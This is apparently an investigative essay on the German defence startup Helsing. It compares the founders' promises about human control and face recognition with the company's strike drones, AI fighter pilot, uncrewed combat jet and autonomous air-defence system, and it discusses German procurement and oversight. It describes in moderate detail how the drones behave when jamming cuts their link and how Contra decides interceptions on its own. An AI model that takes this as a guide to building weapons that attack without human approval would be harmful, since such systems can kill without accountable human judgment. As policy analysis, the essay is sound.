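On 25 February the budget committee approved the contracts with Helsing and Stark, worth a combined €536 million, despite criticism of Thiel's stake in Stark. It was the first time German lawmakers had backed attack drones for the Bundeswehr, according to AFP's *German MPs approve military drones deal with start-ups Stark, Helsing* (2026). The Financial Times, quoted by IMI, put the maximum at €1.46 billion for Helsing and €2.86 billion for Stark. TurDef's *Germany launches €9B strike drone shift led by startups* estimates that the whole programme could reach about €9 billion.

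It is not clear whether the committee attached any condition about human control, such as a ban on attacks without an operator's approval. The known terms cover money and quantities, and the reported objections were about investors, prices and reliability.

Tobias Pflüger, writing for IMI shortly before the vote, complained that people were arguing about whether the drones worked instead of whether Germany should have them. When parliament debated arming the Bundeswehr's drones in 2020 and 2021, ethical criteria for their use were central, if only to justify the purchase. According to Pflüger, nobody mentioned such criteria any more, and parties from the Greens to the AfD were ready to agree.

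The peace movement opposes these weapons in any case, and a well-drafted condition on human approval would hardly have satisfied it. Its opponents could also say that a majority had already answered the question of principle, since Germany had argued about armed drones for well over a decade before Russia's invasion changed most politicians' minds. But that debate was about drones that a pilot steers by remote control, and it did not cover the questions raised by software that finds targets and completes an attack without a connection.

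The order of events supports Pflüger's complaint. The committee approved the money for the drones in February, before parliament could read the government's own account of what controlling them means. That account, the ministry's AI concept, took effect in April, and the Bundestag's research service completed its legal opinion in November.

### What the state itself can inspect

The German state can find out much more about the HX-2 than a journalist can. Fiorenza reports in *Bundeswehr is procuring HX-2 loitering munition, Helsing confirms* that WTD 51, the Bundeswehr's own technical centre in Koblenz, was testing the drone by July 2025. It is not public whether its engineers have tested what the drone does without a link, or what they found.

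The ministry can also set requirements in the contract. In Bundestag printed paper 21/5169, the government wrote that it uses the terms it agrees with companies to influence how they train AI software. It also wrote that training data for systems like Helsing's is stored on servers in Germany or elsewhere in the EU. Unlike an ethics statement on a website, a contract could give the ministry the right to a human approval step that no user can switch off, and to notice from Helsing before an update changes how that step works.

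Germany must carry out a legal review before using a new weapon. For the HX-2, that review would have to cover how the aircraft behaves without a connection, since a change of settings can make an otherwise lawful aircraft legally doubtful. But the Geneva Conventions' first additional protocol does not require governments to publish their reviews, and no review of the HX-2 is publicly known. Members of parliament could at least ask whether one exists and which version of the software it covered.

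The AfD asked more directly whether the Bundeswehr makes companies like Helsing disclose their source code, so that it can rule out hidden functions. The government replied that it values national security and technological sovereignty and includes provisions for key technologies in its contracts. That might mean companies must disclose their code, but it could equally describe a contract that gives the state access only if the company goes bankrupt.

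Helsing can hand over source code, as it did for another product in November 2026. Access will matter even more if Helsing wins a €580 million contract for software that would link Germany's fighters, drones and sensors, which TNW's *Germany wants Helsing to build the brain of its next air war* (2026) describes. If Germany could not inspect that software, it would depend on Helsing to explain how its own air force works.

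Reading the source code would not settle every question about the HX-2. The software recognises tanks with a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a very large number of values set in training. An engineer cannot predict from those values which vehicles the network will confuse, so only tests with many pictures will show how reliable it is.

The rules for the approval step are probably written in ordinary code, which an experienced engineer can read. They cover whether the drone may dive without an operator's confirmation, how long a confirmation lasts and who can change these settings. Inspectors would also need to check that the drones in the depot run the code they have read, for example by compiling it themselves and comparing the result with what is installed. They would have to repeat this check after every update, and Helsing updates its software often.

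Engineers at the technical centre could examine this code without making it public and report to the defence committee behind closed doors on whether an HX-2 can attack a target that nobody has approved. This would reveal nothing to Russia and would give the committee's members an answer before they vote on the next order. Any further contract above €25 million needs the Bundestag's approval, so they could make such a report a condition of funding.

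## What Helsing said it would build and what it has built

Few people outside Helsing and its customers can inspect the software, but anyone can compare the founders' statements about their products with what they later sold. In July 2023, when Helsing mainly supplied software for other manufacturers' weapons, Torsten Reil told WIRED that the company did not make autonomous weapons. "We make the opposite," he said. Gundbert Scherf ruled out face recognition.

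Reil could have meant that Helsing's software at the time helped people to understand a battle and left the attack to them. That was a fair description of a program that analyses enemy radar for a fighter pilot. Or he could have been promising that Helsing would never build a weapon that chooses its own targets. Building such a weapon would break that promise, but it would only make a description of the earlier software out of date.

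### Ten thousand strike drones for Ukraine

The first weapon Helsing supplied in large numbers was the plywood HF-1 drone. In November 2024 the company committed to supplying 4,000 of them, according to the Kyiv Independent's *German company to manufacture 6,000 AI-powered drones for Ukraine*. Germany paid for the drones and Ukraine's defence ministry oversaw the contract, as Mukherjee reported in *Helsing scales up HX-2 strike drones production for Ukraine* (2025). Germany's January 2025 aid update listed 600 HF-1s, according to Rozouvan's *Germany sends more UAVs to Ukraine* (2025). By July 2025, Helsing had delivered 1,950, just under half the order.

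Helsing announced the HX-2 on 2 December 2024 and said it was already producing the drone. An order for 6,000 for Ukraine in February 2025 brought the total across the two orders to 10,000 drones. Nineteen months after Reil's interview, European Pravda's *Ukraine to receive several thousand AI-powered attack drones* (2025) described Helsing as one of the world's largest producers of attack drones.

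The number of HX-2s that have reached Ukraine is less clear. According to Calibre Defence, Brünjes put production capacity at 450 a month in July 2025 and expected a second factory to raise it to about 2,500. In January 2026 Helsing said it was delivering several hundred drones a month to Ukraine, but did not separate the two models. A few weeks later it said that Ukraine had used only a low double-digit number of HX-2s at the front. Interest has grown since then, at least in a version called the HX-2 LT (Rozouvan, *Growing Ukrainian demand for Helsing's HX-2 LT amid Starlink concerns*, 2026).

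Scherf said in 2025 that Helsing made no profit on the HX-2 in Ukraine. The company still benefited from the war, because it could improve its software with combat experience and show other armies a drone that soldiers had used.

By November 2026 the HX-2 had passed its trials with live warheads, but Germany's firm orders still covered only the drone's qualification, despite the parliamentary vote in February, according to Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026).

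Helsing promised "full human control and oversight" when it launched the HX-2. The company's most detailed known statement about human control of the HF-1 came in July 2025, after Ukrainian units had used several hundred of them.

### An AI pilot and a jet without a cockpit

In May and June 2025 Helsing's AI pilot, Centaur, flew a Saab Gripen E over the Baltic Sea against a second Gripen flown by a human. Once the pilot switched it on, Centaur had "full machine control" of the combat manoeuvres, according to Helsing (2025). A safety pilot could take back control at any time. The flights were part of a study of future fighters, under a contract from Sweden's defence procurement agency.

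Helsing writes that Centaur gave "fire commands to the pilot", while Saab (2025) says more mildly that it "cued the pilot to fire". In both accounts the pilot, not Centaur, decided whether to fire, which puts a human in the loop. But the fight took place beyond visual range, so the pilot could not check by eye what Centaur had found. He had to rely on the aircraft's sensors, which also supplied Centaur.

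Helsing's case for buying Centaur makes it even harder for a pilot to reject the software's advice to fire, because it presents the software as far more experienced than the pilot. Stephanie Lingemann, who runs Helsing's air business, told reporters at the 2025 press day that experienced pilots retire with about 5,000 flight hours, while an AI pilot can train for a million in 72 hours, Resilience Media reported. By those figures, the AI gains the experience of 200 careers in three days. In a simulated dogfight that day, an AI-controlled jet dodged a missile with a last-second turn that she said no human could have calculated.

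On 25 September 2025 Helsing presented a full-size model of the CA-1 Europa, an uncrewed combat jet. Centaur can fly it, alone or in a swarm, on missions that include precision strikes deep behind the front. In the launch announcement, Helsing (2025) mentions software that helps operators with "planning, controlling and surveilling" the aircraft, but does not say that a person approves each attack. Reil argued that Europe must not fall behind in such aircraft or depend on others for them.

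Helsing is more explicit about autonomy on its product page, *CA-1 Europa Autonomous Uncrewed Combat Aerial Vehicle*, where it writes that it engineered the jet for "fully autonomous operations in contested and denied environments". An enemy is likely to jam communications in such places. If the jet is meant to attack there, either a person approves the target before the link fails or the software chooses it.

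Approval before take-off would be enough for many targets. A bridge does not move, so a person can study pictures of it for days before sending the jet, much as planners do with a cruise missile. A mobile air-defence launcher is harder, because it may have moved to a hospital car park since the last picture. "Fully autonomous operations" could include attacks on both kinds of target, or only the flying. Helsing needs to explain which it means, especially because the German government uses "fully autonomous" only for weapons beyond human control, which it wants to ban.

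Scherf had made a clearer promise a year earlier, when Helsing agreed to work with Airbus on a different aircraft, an unmanned companion for fighter jets. He said that "we will always have a human in the loop", although the most dangerous parts of a mission would need a high degree of autonomy. Airbus (2024) said that the pilots of the crewed jets would give the orders and keep the authority to decide. Human control is more plausible when a pilot is flying nearby than when a CA-1 is attacking on its own, hundreds of kilometres from its operator.

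The CA-1 has not flown yet, so the lack of a promise is weaker evidence than it would be for a finished weapon. Reuters' *Germany's Helsing unveils 'Europa' combat drone* (2025) gave 2027 as the date of the first flight. In June 2026 Helsing narrowed that to early 2027 and said the attack version was due to enter service in 2029 and the electronic warfare version in 2031. Its press releases up to then named partners for the jet, including the sensor maker Hensoldt, but no buyer.

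### Air defence and the products of 2026

Helsing moved into more fields in 2026. Helsing's *Latest News* lists a joint venture with the German space company OHB for reconnaissance satellites in May and a research robot called RX-1 in June. Clarity, its targeting software, followed in November. Helsing promises that an operator using Clarity must select each target and authorise its transfer to a weapon.

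Helsing's promise is looser for Contra, the air-defence system it presented in October. Safronov (2026) writes in *Helsing Developed the Contra Autonomous AI-Controlled Air Defense System* that Contra combines data from many sensors and "autonomously decides on target interception while maintaining human oversight". The wording is his summary of a company presentation. Helsing has already signed a contract to supply Contra, although its two interceptors are still in testing.

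There are practical reasons for giving such a system more freedom. Contra is meant to deal with hundreds or thousands of drones and missiles at once. If 100 arrived within five minutes, an operator would have three seconds to approve each interception. According to Linnemann (2026), in *CONTRA*, Scherf explained that an interceptor that misses can turn round and try again. Nobody could usefully approve every new attempt. Most of the targets are unmanned, so a correct decision usually kills nobody.

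The danger is a wrong decision, such as shooting down an airliner. An operator who can only supervise Contra would have to spot that mistake among a hundred correct interceptions.

"Human oversight" could mean that the operator approves each interception, approves the response to a whole raid at once or can only stop the system. Airbus (2026) is more open about its competing interceptor drone, Bird of Prey. The drone asks the operator for permission to attack, but customers can set it up to go ahead if the operator does not intervene. It can therefore operate with a human in the loop or on it. Helsing could publish the same kind of information about Contra without giving an enemy anything useful.

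| Launch or order | Product | Orders and status | What Helsing said about human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | HF-1 strike drone | 4,000 ordered for Ukraine; 1,950 delivered by July 2025 | A person signs off each attack (July 2025) |
| December 2024 | HX-2 strike drone | 6,000 ordered for Ukraine; German firm orders for qualification only by November 2026 | "Full human control and oversight" |
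| June 2025 | Centaur AI pilot | Flown under a Swedish study contract | The pilot fires and can take back control |
| September 2025 | CA-1 Europa combat jet | In development; first flight due in early 2027 | Operators plan, control and watch the mission |
| October 2026 | Contra air defence | Contract signed; interceptors in testing | Human oversight, in Safronov's summary |
| November 2026 | Clarity targeting software | Trials with German troops | The operator selects and authorises each target |

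Helsing's promises differ by type of product. It promises approval of individual targets where soldiers attack vehicles and positions on the ground, but its promises for the jet and for air defence are vaguer. The promises did not simply grow weaker over time, since the one for Clarity, the newest product, is among the strictest.

Helsing's use of the word "autonomous" has changed more clearly. In 2023 Reil described the company's products as the opposite of autonomous weapons, but two years later it was advertising an "autonomous fighter jet". In ordinary English that is an autonomous weapon, though a diplomat in Geneva might say it depends on who approves the jet's targets.

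Before the Bundestag voted on the HX-2 in February 2026, Scherf also said that "No machine in our system makes any decision", according to osna.fm. That is now hard to reconcile with Contra, which has to decide which interceptor chases which drone even if a person approves every launch.

### Why the strike drones still wait for a person

The strike drones are the best place to check whether Helsing's promise limits what it builds, because the company has sold thousands of them and says it leaves out a function it could include. Helsing may leave the function out on principle, or because its customers want a human in the loop anyway, in which case the promise doesn't require the company to give anything up. The promise may also be no limit at all, if Helsing will reword it when a new product requires that.

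At the press day, Brünjes gave the best evidence that Helsing acts on principle. According to Resilience Media, he said Helsing programs its drones to abort an attack when they lose contact and to return to the last point where they had a connection. A person must then decide again whether to attack. Helsing's written material leaves open what a drone does if the link fails before a person approves the attack, so this answer rests on a manager's spoken statement.

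The rule has a military disadvantage. A drone that turns back because of jamming uses up its battery, and its target may be gone by the time it returns. A company that cared only about destroying tanks would let the drone carry on.

At the press day, reporters also learned that terminal guidance takes the drone to its target without a link. This is compatible with Brünjes's rule if the drone turns back when it loses contact before the operator's confirmation and flies on when it loses contact afterwards. But the rule is hard to reconcile with the product information in which Helsing advertised that the HX-2 could search for and engage targets without a signal. No outsider is known to have tested which account is correct.

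There is equally good evidence that customers set the limit. Calibre Defence's article gives both the company's own commitment and demand from Western armed forces as reasons for the design, and does not show which mattered more. Brünjes said Ukraine did not want the HX-2's automatic target recognition at all. A country fighting for its survival has more reason than most to want a drone that can attack on its own. If even Ukraine asked for less autonomy than Helsing could provide, the company did not have to refuse a request for more.

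Germany has since changed its demands. Eckert reported that under the defence ministry's AI concept of April 2026, not every use of a weapon requires human interaction. There is no sign so far that Helsing is starting to offer drones without the approval step, as it should be if it had kept the step only because Germany insisted on it. In May, Navy Leaders still described an operator in the loop for all strike decisions, and the promise for Clarity in November was just as strict.

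That is only slight evidence that Helsing is acting on principle, because eight months is a short time in arms procurement, and permitting an attack without approval is different from ordering a drone that can carry one out. Britain, Ukraine and other customers may also still want the approval step, and keeping one version of the software for all of them is cheaper.

The jet and the air-defence system are the main evidence that nothing limits the company. Helsing cannot easily blame a customer for how it describes the CA-1, because it develops weapons before it has government orders for them, according to Industriemagazin's *3,4 Milliarden Euro gegen die alte Rüstungsindustrie*. At the press day, Helsing's team said that venture-funded companies like it spend 30% to 40% on research and development without waiting for contracts, compared with around 3% at traditional arms companies. The early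 design choices, and the decision not to mention human approval at the launch, were therefore largely Helsing's own.

A company with no limits would probably advertise attacks without human approval as an advantage of the HX-2. Jamming is the drone's biggest problem at the front, so the ability to choose a target when the link fails would be an obvious selling point. Helsing has come close to that claim in some of its product information, though it keeps adding that a person stays involved. It may do so only to protect its reputation with engineers and politicians, but this is still a limit for as long as that reputation matters.

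Helsing's principles and its customers' demands have probably both favored the approval step for the strike drones, so the company has not had to choose between them. Helsing deserves credit for the step, but not yet for giving anything up to keep it. It has not made the same commitment for the CA-1 and Contra.

### What would settle it

A difficult order would distinguish between the explanations. Suppose a NATO country on Russia's border offers to buy 5,000 HX-2s, provided they attack any tank in a certain strip of land if jamming cuts the link to the operator. If Helsing refused and lost the order, that would be strong evidence that it acts on principle. If it delivered the drones, that would mean customers had been setting the limit. If it delivered them and still promised full human control, on the grounds that an officer had drawn the strip on a map, the promise would have no fixed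 meaning.

Helsing has not named any order it turned down for such a reason. If it published how many requests it had received for attacks without human approval, even zero would be informative, because it would mean no customer had tested the commitment.

A weaker test would be whether Helsing has withheld a function that a customer wanted. Ukrainian soldiers might, for example, ask for the drone to continue its attack instead of returning to the last point of contact. Soldiers' complaints about a withheld function tend to reach the press eventually. The known complaints about the HX-2 concern failed launches, unstable video and lost connections, not the approval step.

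Before the attack version of the CA-1 enters service, which is planned for 2029, somebody has to decide whether it may release a weapon after losing contact with its operator. Helsing could show that it acts on principle by publishing its own rule before the first customer writes one into a contract.

### Whether the war explains the change

Helsing's best defence is that Russia's full-scale invasion changed what democracies need, and that Reil was describing the company's products as of 2023. The second point is plausible. Navy Leaders dates the HX-2's development to 2024, so Reil was probably not concealing a nearly finished drone. A company should also be able to enter a new business without its critics treating everything it said in old interviews as a binding commitment.

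Russia's invasion of Ukraine is a poor explanation for the change. It began in February 2022, so if it was a reason to build autonomous weapons, it was already a reason 17 months later, when Reil told WIRED that Helsing made the opposite.

A stronger version of the defence is that the war changed after the interview. Both sides used far more drones, and jamming made them hard to steer by radio. Scherf said at the launch of the HX-2 that electronic warfare "had threatened to erode the ability to act" and that Helsing was giving it back to operators. By that account, terminal guidance extends a person's decision through the last part of the flight rather than replacing it. Contra similarly responds to a new threat, since Russia now uses faster drones than it did in 2023.

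This defence mostly works for the HX-2, because a drone that finishes an attack on a tank an operator chose can still be the opposite of a weapon that chooses its own targets. The defence is weaker for a jet that Helsing designed for fully autonomous operations.

Critics can accept these military reasons and still object that a commitment limits nothing if it gives way to each new threat, since every war produces them. Brünjes has already named the next occasion, a full-scale war with Russia or China. If the 2023 statement described only Helsing's products at the time, the same may be true of the 2025 statement that a person signs off each attack. A ministry that buys drones to use for ten years needs to know whether that will remain the case.

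This objection is correct, and Helsing could easily meet it by separating descriptions, such as "Our current drones require approval", from promises. A promise could read, "We will not sell a drone that attacks people or vehicles without approval, and we will announce it publicly if we change this rule." This would still leave the company free to change its mind in an emergency.

### The promise on face recognition

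Scherf's statement on face recognition is the clearest red line either founder has drawn. Software either has the function or lacks it, so applying the red line doesn't require agreement on what "control" or "autonomous" means. A single Helsing product with the function would cross the line.

Nothing publicly known about Helsing's products contradicts this commitment. The HX-2 recognises vehicles and other military targets. Clarity can detect whether people are at a location, but that is different from establishing who they are. Helsing says it does not intend Clarity for tracking individuals in order to kill them.

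Lura, Helsing's underwater software, can identify a particular ship by comparing its sound with earlier recordings, according to Resilience Media. Face recognition similarly compares a new image with stored images of known people. Helsing's promise not to build face recognition therefore presumably rules out something its engineers could make.

So far this commitment has restricted Helsing little, because a drone built to attack tanks doesn't need to identify faces. Without a zoom lens, a drone camera that covers an angle of 30 degrees with an image 1,920 pixels wide also couldn't identify anyone from 200 metres away. Each pixel would cover more than 5 centimetres, so a face would be only about three pixels across.

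Scherf's promise on face recognition could require Helsing to turn down more business as it finds new customers. At a security trade fair in Nuremberg in February 2026, the company emphasised that many of its technologies have both civilian and military uses and that its software could serve different military and security organisations, according to Barone. Police forces and intelligence services are much more likely than an artillery unit to ask for face recognition. The EU's AI Act restricts live face recognition by police in public places but exempts purely military systems, so the promise goes further than the act in Helsing's main business.

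Scherf's promise is also narrow. An army can identify a person by his phone, voice or car and attack him without seeing his face. Software that combines reports, radio signals and drone pictures could help find a particular man without breaking that promise. A broader rule against software that identifies particular people as targets would cover all of these methods. Helsing's stated intention for Clarity is closer to this rule, but it does not prevent a customer from using the software differently.

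Helsing's ethics statement does not include the face-recognition promise or list any function the company refuses to build. Helsing could add the promise in one sentence, and an employee later asked to write face-matching code for Clarity could then point to a written rule instead of an old magazine interview.
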